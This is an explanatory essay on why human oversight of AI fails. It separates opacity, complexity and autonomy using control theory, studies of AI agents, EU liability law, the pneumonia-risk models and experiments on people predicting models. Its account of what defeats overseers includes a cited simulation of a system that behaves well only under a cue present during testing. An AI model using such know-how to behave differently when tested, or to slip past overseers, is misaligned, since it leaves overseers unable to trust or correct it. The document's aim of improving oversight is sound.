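# Opacity, autonomy and complexity as separate causes of failure in the oversight of AI

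## What an overseer needs in order to control a system

Human oversight of AI means watching what a system does, understanding it, and correcting the system when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person or team responsible for this. Laws on AI require oversight and AI companies promise it, but they usually give little detail about what the overseer needs to succeed.

Overseers fail for many reasons, including boredom and bad management. Three of the reasons lie in the system they oversee. Opacity means that the overseer cannot get the facts they need about the system's state or workings. Complexity means that the overseer can get the facts but cannot work out what they imply in the time available. Autonomy means that the system chooses and carries out actions without waiting for the overseer. People often treat these as one problem when they call AI a "black box", which does harm because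 a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. For example, keeping a complete record of an action does not stop it, and adding a stop button does not help the overseer judge when to press it.

Oversight is a loop in which the overseer observes something about the system, updates their understanding of it, acts, and observes the result. Engineers studied such loops long before anyone applied them to AI, and their account of what a loop requires is a good starting point.

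### Four conditions for control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on why accidents happen in complex engineered systems, Leveson (2011) follows W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) in setting out four conditions for controlling any process. The controller must have a goal (the goal condition), be able to affect the state of the system (the action condition), be or contain a model of the system (the model condition), and be able to find out what state the system is in (the observability condition). A controller can be a person or a device. A thermostat meets these conditions with a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a crude rule about how heating changes a room, and a thermometer. An air traffic controller needs a much larger model to meet them.

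The controller uses its model of the system to choose actions, and feedback keeps the model up to date. According to Leveson, the model has to contain the current values of the system's variables, the relationships that should hold among them, and the ways in which the system can change. When the model no longer matches the system, the controller may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right one too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long.

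Opacity can be matched to a failure of observability, complexity to a failure of the overseer's model of the system, and autonomy to a failure of action. This match is an interpretation used here to sort failures of AI oversight. Leveson does not make it, and it needs some care in borderline cases.

Leveson classes two accidents as failures of the controller's model, because in each the controller had a false picture of the current state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the doors of the car deck were shut. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, treated noise from a sensor as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. The captain lacked a fact that a working indicator on the bridge would have given him, whereas the lander's computer received the signal but misinterpreted it. From here on, complexity refers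 to cases like the lander's, where the overseer has the facts but still cannot work out in time what follows from them.

An overseer can still stop an AI system that acts without waiting, but has less time in which stopping it does any good. Leveson points out that every control loop has delays: the device that carries out a command may respond slowly, the process may change slowly, and the sensors may report only at intervals. Autonomy defeats the action condition when the system acts faster than the overseer can complete this loop. A highly autonomous system may still leave the overseer plenty of opportunity to correct it if it acts slowly and its actions are easy to undo.

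The remaining condition, the goal condition, does not correspond to any property of the system. Leveson's account of Walkerton, an Ontario town where *E. coli* bacteria got into the public water supply in 2000, shows how it fails. The provincial government had dropped *E. coli* from its drinking water surveillance in 1996 and closed the whole programme a year later, which was a loss of observability. But the government still received warnings. In January 2000, three months before the accident, environment ministry staff told it that the lack of monitoring was a serious concern, and it ignored them. Better instruments do not help when an overseer has been told of a problem and does not act.

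### A gauge and a lever

A hypothetical example shows why the conditions need separate repairs. A machine contains two quantities that both start at 1 and do not affect each other. At every step, one shrinks by 10% and the other grows by 10%, so after *t* steps they equal 0.9^*t* and 1.1^*t*. The machine breaks if the growing quantity exceeds 2.

| Step | Shrinking quantity | Growing quantity |
|---|---|---|
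| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

Suppose the operator has one gauge, which shows only the shrinking quantity, and one lever, which would stop the growing quantity at once. As the gauge falls to 0.43, the machine appears to be settling down. The readings would be the same if the growing quantity did not exist, so even a skilled operator could not detect it from them. The operator could pull the lever as a precaution, which works where stopping has few drawbacks, but this would be following a standing rule rather than responding to anything observed in the machine.

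Suppose the gauge now shows the growing quantity and the lever moves only the shrinking one. The operator sees 1.10, then 1.21, and can calculate that the reading will pass 2 a little after the seventh step, but moving the lever will not change that.

A lever that controls the right quantity can fail in the same way if it is too slow. Suppose the operator pulls it at step 5, when the gauge reads 1.61. If the lever takes two steps to work, the growth stops at 1.95 and the machine survives. If it takes three, the quantity reaches 2.14 and the machine fails. In practice, the effect of autonomy is more like a slow lever than a disconnected one.

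In the last version, the gauge shows the growing quantity, but a panel of thirty two-way switches replaces the lever. The panel acts promptly, and the positions of all thirty switches together determine whether the growth stops, continues unchanged or speeds up. A manual gives the full rule, so the operator has all the information, but the rule offers no shortcut to finding a setting that stops the growth. There are 2^30 possible settings, about 1.07 billion, and an operator who needs one step to work out the effect of each setting by hand has checked seven when the gauge reads 1.95.

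This fault depends on who has to work out the right setting and how much time they have. A computer that checked a million settings a second would check them all in about eighteen minutes, so the fault disappears if a step lasts an hour. No computer, however fast, would have helped the operator whose gauge measured the wrong quantity.

A machine with all three faults has its gauge on the shrinking quantity, its panel wired to that same quantity, and a rule too long to work through. If only the gauge is moved, the operator can watch the growth but cannot affect it from the panel. If only the panel is rewired, the operator could stop the growth but has no reason to try and no way to find the right setting. If only the computer is supplied, the operator knows precisely how to adjust a quantity that does not matter. In every case the growing quantity still reaches 2.14 after eight steps. Making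 two of the repairs is no better than making one, so barring luck or a blind precaution, the machine survives only with all three.

All of the repairs are necessary, so an experimenter who tried them one at a time, and looked only at whether the machine broke, would wrongly conclude that none of them worked.

The example is simpler than real life because its two quantities never affect each other. Suppose instead that at each step one hundredth of the growing quantity leaks into the shrinking one. After one step, the gauge on the shrinking quantity reads 0.91 instead of 0.90. An operator who knows about the leak can subtract 0.90, multiply by 100, and recover the growing quantity's starting value of 1. Most real systems have leaks like this, which is one reason people dispute whether complexity is just a kind of opacity.

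### Two recent lists

Writers on AI have their own lists of what oversight requires. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an effective overseer is someone who can be relied on to reduce it. They say such a person needs four things.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation. A stop button that does not work offers only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. Self-control is the ability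 to settle on a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to pay attention. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles might be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, in which case the overseer lacks self-control even with adequate controls and information. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

They also claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together suffice for moral responsibility. It follows that an organisation cannot make someone responsible for a system merely by appointing them to watch it.

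In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh raise a similar worry based on fieldwork. They study AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's plan may not fit the goal, or its actions may not follow the plan, and the user is supposed to catch these errors. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control."

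They name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge is realistically understanding what the agent can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. Observation is seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output. Control is the power to direct its work, such as by limiting which data it may open or which actions it may take without confirmation. Intervention is acting in time to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or to undo its actions.

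Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Yet Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly emphasised intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

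The lists line up with the older conditions roughly as follows.

| Condition in Leveson | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Property that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Epistemic access | Observation | Opacity |
| Model | Epistemic access | Knowledge, and part of observation | Complexity |
| Action | Causal power | Control and intervention | Autonomy |
| Goal | Fitting intentions | No counterpart | None |
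| No counterpart | Self-control | No counterpart | None |

The biggest difference is that Sterz and colleagues put everything the overseer needs to know under one heading. That may be good enough for deciding whether a person deserves blame, since neither someone who never received the facts nor someone who could not make sense of them knew what was happening. But it is too coarse for repairing the oversight, because the first person needs better records and the second needs help understanding the records they have.

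Passi and Singh give an example of the second predicament. In a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, researchers asked which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which made a log of 7,230 words. A user had the whole conversation, but would have had to read a text as long as a research paper to check where the answer came from.

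Passi and Singh also usefully split the action condition into limits set beforehand and intervention. A limit such as denying an agent access to a folder still holds when the agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene. However, their four components omit the overseer's motives and attention, which Sterz and colleagues were right to include, though Passi and Singh do urge organisations to give overseers time, training and authority.

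Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, and Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so neither list is an experimental result. Both lists agree with an account of control that goes back to 1956, which is some reassurance that they identify real requirements but doesn't show how much each one matters.

### The cleaning robot and the stroller

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022, treats opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity together as obstacles to compensation for harm involving AI. Under the fault-based rules common in EU countries, an injured person usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The Commission argued that the three properties could make this excessively difficult or even impossible. It was concerned with victims after the harm, but someone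 overseeing a system as it runs also has to work out why it did what it did.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, describes each property separately. Autonomous systems perform tasks with little or no direct human intervention, and people set the broad objectives but do not specify the outputs or the means. Opacity makes it hard to explain how a system got from a given input to its output. Complexity comes from the number of parts, since a trained model can have more than a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and one machine can combine several AI systems. The report notes that some complex systems, such as elaborate sets of hand-written rules, can still be understood after the event. Another difficulty it lists is that some systems keep adapting while in use and are hard to predict.

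They then reduced the problem to two situations. In one, the AI system takes an action that no human determined in advance. In the other, nobody can understand how the system came to act as it did, mainly because of opacity and complexity. The two situations can occur together or separately. This division clearly separates autonomy from the other two causes, but it groups opacity and complexity together.

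Their illustration is an invented case prepared with AI experts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A company runs a fleet of cleaning robots in a city's pedestrian areas. An employee in a remote control centre assigns robots to areas and monitors many of them at once. Somebody parks a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and a robot drives into the stroller, slightly injuring the baby.

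There are many possible causes. The vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. The supplier may have failed to distribute a software update, or the company may have failed to install it. A recent update may have made things worse if engineers raised the confidence threshold for detecting obstacles to stop the robots avoiding ones that were not there. The employee may have been inattentive or had a poor interface. An attacker may have interfered with the sensors.

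Autonomy is easy to find here. The employee chose the area, and no person chose that the robot should drive forward at that moment. The other two properties come apart when an expert gets hold of the logs. According to the European Commission, the expert could establish that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. The raw sensor data might look correct, which would let the expert rule out jamming. The expert could also suspect a connection between the missed detection and the decision to keep moving. But the route planner and the low-level controllers are complex AI models too, and even with the logs an expert may be unable to trace a clear causal line from any particular input to the collision. Disclosure deals with the missing facts and leaves a problem of interpretation behind. (Some of what remains may still be opacity, if the logs do not capture what went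 on inside the models.)

The European Commission's proposal seems to take account of this, because it offered two remedies. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the defendant could show that the claimant had reasonable access to enough "evidence and expertise" to prove the link. Access to evidence addresses opacity, and access to expertise partly addresses complexity. Neither remedy would have helped the employee stop the robot, but both were rules about compensation and were not meant to do that.

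The European Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. The IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the stated reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The dispute was over whether to legislate, and in May 2025 the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October 2025 in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

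## Opacity: when the fact that matters cannot be seen

An overseer who cannot see inside a system has to judge it by its behaviour, usually in tests. This can fail because systems that behave alike in tests sometimes behave differently afterwards.

Take two tiny neural networks that turn any number into its size without the sign, so that 2 and −2 both give 2. Both use a standard component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. They differ only in where their adjustable numbers (*k*, *a* and *b*) sit:

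Network A: output = *k* × (ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*))

Network B: output = *a* × ReLU(*x*) + *b* × ReLU(−*x*)

When *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, the two networks give the same output for every input. Suppose a developer then trains both further, using only positive numbers, until the output is 1.5 times the input. In network A, *k* rises to 1.5. In network B, *a* rises to 1.5 but *b* stays at 1, because ReLU(−*x*) is 0 for every training example. Given −2, network A now returns 3 and network B returns 2. Anyone who had seen the two formulas could have predicted this difference, which no earlier test of the outputs could have revealed.

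The example simplifies an experiment from Lehman and Stanley's *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They built some networks by hand so that one mechanism served both halves of the number line, and trained others from scratch to give the same outputs. They then trained all the networks repeatedly on one half and measured the errors on the other. The hand-built networks stayed substantially more accurate on the other half, though too large a change in slope could damage them too.

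Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a similar contrast between two networks that draw a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. The researchers trained the other by the usual method until it drew exactly the same skull. Changing one number inside the bred network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, while changes inside the other tended to produce incoherent distortions. These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large AI models may be as disorganised inside as the second one. But nobody can see all of a large model's behaviour in a single picture, so its overseers start with less information than the researchers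 had here.

Tests also leave out most of the situations that real systems will meet. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simulation of two systems, one of which behaves well only when a certain cue is present. The cue was always present during testing, and in 100,000 trials each, the cue-dependent system failed 8 times and the other 9 times. In simulated use, where the cue was sometimes missing, the cue-dependent system failed 48,381 times and the other 24 times. Because this difference was built into the simulation, the result shows that a system can do well in tests and still fail often in use, but not how common such systems are.

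### Kinds of opacity

An overseer may be unable to see the facts for several reasons, and these reasons call for different remedies. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) names three: someone keeps the facts secret, the overseer lacks the technical skill to read them, or machine learning produces something that does not fit the way people reason.

Secrecy is common among AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index changed the questions and added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, an outsider cannot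 tell whether a model can solve the test problems or has already seen them.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, focuses on opacity that remains even for experts with full access, rather than opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: which algorithm a system follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run. An overseer can have any of these without the others.

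People can lose track of the algorithm in a climate model, for example. Programmers join many smaller models and add patches to make the combined model run, until its tidy description no longer quite matches what it does.

Researchers can also know the algorithm and still be wrong about the code. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed, even though the packages were widely used.

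Someone who knows the algorithm and the code perfectly can still miss errors that arise when the program runs. When a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the program will not reveal this. Input data can also cause problems that the code does not show. Some courts have used software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias, and finding it requires knowing how the data was collected.

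| What the overseer lacks | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Facts that somebody is withholding | Disclosure to the public or to an auditor |
| The skill to read the facts | Training, or an expert's help |
| Knowledge of the algorithm, including one learned from data | A model simple enough to read, or research into what the trained model has learned |
| Knowledge of how the code carries it out | A map of the program's parts, or comparison with an independently written version |
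| Knowledge of a particular run | Logs, hardware checks, and records of where the data came from |

A law that forces a company to publish its code will not prevent or reveal a flipped bit. It also will not reveal what a neural network has learned, because most of what the network does depends on numbers set by training rather than on the code.

### Published weights

These numbers, called weights, are sometimes public. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides all the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Anyone with these can calculate exactly what the model will do with a given input.

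Publishing a model's weights removes some secrecy, because outsiders can then audit the model and experiment on its internals. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot repeat the training without the data and the training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an open-weight release does not necessarily include them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, yet they averaged only 30 in the index compiled by Wan and colleagues.

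Even if a company published all of this, its overseers would still be looking at unlabelled numbers. In an ordinary program, a programmer who wants to store whether a patient has asthma creates a variable and usually gives it a sensible name. In a neural network, a weight sets how strongly one artificial neuron's output affects the next neuron. Nobody chose what that output should stand for, so nobody wrote it down, and there may not be a good name for it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that features constructed by a machine may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

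A simple network might take 46 facts about a patient, including whether they have asthma, and pass them all to 20 neurons, which feed a final estimate of risk. The first layer has 46 × 20 = 920 weights, and 20 of them apply to asthma. Some of those 20 may be positive and others negative, and their influence on the estimate can change with the other 45 facts. An overseer can look up all 20 without learning whether the network treats asthma as dangerous. Large models have billions of weights and many layers.

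Tracing the calculation does not solve this. Creel notes that someone with an image and a smaller network's weights could in principle follow every neuron's response and correctly predict how the network will classify the image. They still would not know why it gave that answer or how much each neuron contributed.

Even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learned, as Stein and Raidl (2026) observe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They attribute this largely to the complexity of training, in which small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results. The overseer's immediate problem is still that a fact they need is not available in any usable form, although some people would call the whole problem complexity because of its cause.

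### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a medical research project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. The models would only have advised, with one risk estimate per patient, so this is a good case for studying opacity with little interference from autonomy or complexity.

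*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On a second dataset, of 14,199 patients, the neural network's lead was only about 0.02.

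Another model in the project was less accurate but learned rules that anyone could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors worked out a likely explanation. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and they had probably sought help sooner as well. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. None of the 46 facts recorded in the second dataset showed whether a patient had received intensive care, so a model trained on it would attribute the benefit of that care to asthma.

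The rule described the data correctly but would have been dangerous as a guide to admission. Following it could have meant sending asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low. (An insurer could safely use the same rule to predict deaths under existing care.) Ordinary testing could not reveal the danger, because the patients in the test data had received the same kind of care as those in the training data. Using the asthma pattern would tend to improve a model's score on that test.

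The researchers inferred from the readable model that the neural network must have learned the pattern too. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected it because they did not know what else it had learned. If pregnant patients had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

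They might have discovered the asthma pattern in the network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Testing each of the 46 facts this way would be practical. But some patterns appear only in combinations of facts, and there are 1,035 possible pairs, plus all the larger groups. This kind of probing therefore works best when the overseer already suspects a particular pattern.

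About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It has the form:

log odds of death = baseline + sum of *f*(one fact) + sum of *g*(two facts together)

Each fact has its own function *f*, and a few selected pairs of facts have a function *g*. A doctor can view each of the 56 functions as a graph or a heat map. Because the model adds the functions together, the asthma graph shows whether asthma raises or lowers the estimate. A contribution of −0.5, for example, would take a patient from a 10% risk of death to about 6%. The readable model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was readable without being less accurate here.

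The graphs showed that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, as expected, but also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected, but had not yet confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. If they were right, rejecting the neural network was a good decision, because a team that fixed only the asthma problem would probably have left the other two in place.

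Keeping a doctor in charge would not have revealed this. The doctor would have seen a single number, such as a 5% risk of death, that combined asthma with the patient's other characteristics. A low number could mean that the patient's other signs were reassuring. If the patient was sent home and survived, that would be consistent with a true risk of either 5% or 15%.

People can sometimes catch an opaque system's mistakes without understanding the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. The reviewer can check the software's output against the video, but a doctor given a single estimate of a patient's risk has no similar way to tell whether it is wrong.

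A doctor who knew that asthma was dangerous might have ignored the estimate and admitted the patient. This would have protected the patient, but the doctor would not have learned that the model counted asthma as lowering the risk, and might have trusted its estimate for a later patient with chest pain. Overriding the model could even have hidden the fault, because if the asthma patient recovered in intensive care, the low estimate of risk would look correct in the records.

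### Recognising an opacity failure

To find out whether opacity caused a failure, an investigator can ask what would have prevented it. A doctor using the pneumonia network could have studied the 5% estimate for hours, with full authority to overrule the model or switch it off, and still not have found the asthma rule. Telling the doctor that the model lowered its estimates for asthma patients would have been enough. Once the doctors in the original project were shown the rule, they needed only a meeting to see what was wrong, and no new powers.

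In an opacity failure, one missing fact would have helped the overseer, but more time and more authority would not have. The overseer must have been able to use the fact as it stood, so handing over 920 weights would not count. The overseer must also not have had the fact already. The Ontario government had been warned before the Walkerton outbreak, so repeating the warning might have changed nothing.

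## Complexity: when everything is visible but the consequences cannot be worked out

Complexity defeats oversight when the overseer has the relevant facts but cannot work out what follows from them. This difficulty has three main sources: size (the number of parts the overseer has to take into account), depth (the number of steps between a rule and its result), and interaction (the effect that parts have on one another). Interaction can make a whole system behave in ways that nobody would expect from studying the parts one by one. Large AI systems usually have all three, but any one can be enough to defeat an overseer.

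### Depth: the five-state busy beaver

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has a few internal states, an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the "busy beaver" game. In one version, the goal is to find the largest number of steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, if its tape starts full of zeros. Machines that run forever do not count. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete table of the winning five-state machine.

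| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | Stop | Write 0, move left, go to A |

Anyone can follow these ten entries with a pencil. Starting in state A, the machine writes four 1s in its first four steps, erases two of them in the sixth and seventh, and has five 1s on the tape after the tenth. Nothing in these steps suggests when, or whether, the machine will read a 0 while in state E, which is the only way it can stop. It stops after 47,176,870 steps. A person doing one step a second without a break would need about 546 days.

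A modern computer can do the same work easily, so an overseer can find out what this table does by running it on one. But running a machine gives an answer only if the machine stops. If another machine is still going after 47 million steps, or 47 trillion, it might stop at the next step or never.

For this reason, it took 35 years to prove that the machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, was the winner. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it. Each of the ten entries in a five-state table has 21 possible values (two symbols times two directions times five states, plus "stop"), so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never reaches, and removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789. In spring 2024 an online collaboration, most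 of whose members had no academic post, completed a computer-checked proof that each of these machines either stops by step 47,176,870 or never stops.

The general methods all failed on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, far too many to reach by watching it run.

A rule can be short, public and free of randomness, and still be unpredictable to anyone who does not run it or do original mathematics. No method can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will stop. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 25 states that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so predicting whether it will stop means settling the conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

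Busy beavers are an extreme case, because people searched for them among trillions of alternatives. Many long calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula for the growing quantity in the gauge-and-lever example gives its value after a million steps as easily as after one. Even among the five-state machines that don't simply loop, a single technique settled more than 99.87%. Depth prevents oversight only when no shortcut is known, and the length of the rule is a poor guide to whether one exists.

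When there is no shortcut for predicting what a system will do, running a copy in advance works well if the system's behaviour depends only on its own rule, as the busy beaver's does. It is less useful for a system that responds to the outside world, because a trial run covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

### Size: what people can calculate for themselves

Size is easier to study in the laboratory. Researchers show people an entire model, or an explanation of it, and measure how well they can predict its output, a property called simulatability.

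Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through three small models by hand: a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), a logistic regression, and a neural network with three neurons in its middle layer. Each person followed instructions through the arithmetic to work out a model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs, then said what the answer would be after a small change to those inputs. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

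| Model | Correct on the original inputs | Correct on the changed inputs | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get about half of the answers right in each of the first two columns. On the changed inputs, people did not do significantly better than guessing with the neural network, even though they could see their own earlier calculations. Some spent more than half an hour on it.

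Slack and colleagues also counted the operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that each model needed to reach its answer. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees, perhaps because the regressions and networks covered a narrower range of counts. Every network also had a higher count than every regression, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the count from that of the type of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. The simple pneumonia network described earlier needs 920 multiplications in its first layer alone.

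Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept the type of explanation fixed and varied its complexity. They used sets of if-then rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines in some experiments, and 1, 3 or 5 new concepts in others. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying the main rule. The analysis includes 367 of the 900 people who took part in the six experiments. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions.

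Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept appeared within the rule that used it than when it had its own name and definition. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, although longer models did reduce accuracy in an earlier experiment with apartment prices. Lage and colleagues think the added difficulty slowed people down instead of causing mistakes because the instructions put accuracy first and speed second.

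Going from one new concept to five would add about 24 seconds to each answer. An overseer who checks 200 decisions a day would need another 80 minutes, and without that time would have to skip some decisions or hurry. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives some evidence about hurrying. In its study, people under time pressure predicted a model best from explanations with few factors. Without time pressure, explanations that followed the model more faithfully worked just as well as those with few factors.

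Small increases in the size of an explanation may not matter. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw a decision tree that approximated the network, with two or three levels of questions. Others saw three or six weights, and a third group saw a mixture of trees and weights. The larger versions were not significantly harder to use. But a tree with three levels contains at most seven questions, so this result is only weak evidence about models with thousands of parts.

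The choice of task had a larger effect. People who had learned the tree for mushrooms predicted the network correctly 79% of the time with the tree in front of them and 64% without it. People did much worse when they had to change one attribute so that the network would give the opposite answer. For wines, they succeeded in 27% of attempts after learning from trees and 44% after learning from weights. An overseer correcting a system faces this harder task because they have to find a change that produces the right result.

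Counting an algorithm's operations can also exaggerate how hard its behavior is to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people feeds of political posts, each ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants saw only the ranking and had to say which of two new posts the algorithm would put higher. They predicted well even when the algorithm used a large language model, provided that it followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When an algorithm failed one of these criteria, their accuracy was close to chance, even if the algorithm only counted certain words.

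This is good evidence that people can predict a huge model without tracing its calculations. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a person who predicts ordinary cases by asking "is this post about politics?" will be wrong where the model's idea of politics differs from their own, and those may be the cases an overseer most needs to find.

None of these experiments asked people to work through a model close to the size of a large language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are hard to scale up, and that researchers now often use language models as test subjects instead. A language model's success at predicting another model would not show that a human overseer could do the same.

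### Interaction: Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that some technologies make such accidents inevitable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traced this to two properties. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack in which to stop it.

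Perrow argued that a system can have interactive complexity or tight coupling without the other, although a nuclear plant has both. A university has interactive complexity, because a change in one department can cause odd problems in another, but it is loosely coupled, so most problems can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, because a breach quickly floods whatever lies below, but engineers know in advance how that will happen.

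Complexity and tight coupling are dangerous together for two reasons. First, designers can guard against the failure of each part, but they cannot check every combination of failures to find the few that are harmful. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Second, when a harmful combination occurs, the operators see symptoms that fit no pattern they know. They could probably make sense of them eventually, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads while they are still working it out.

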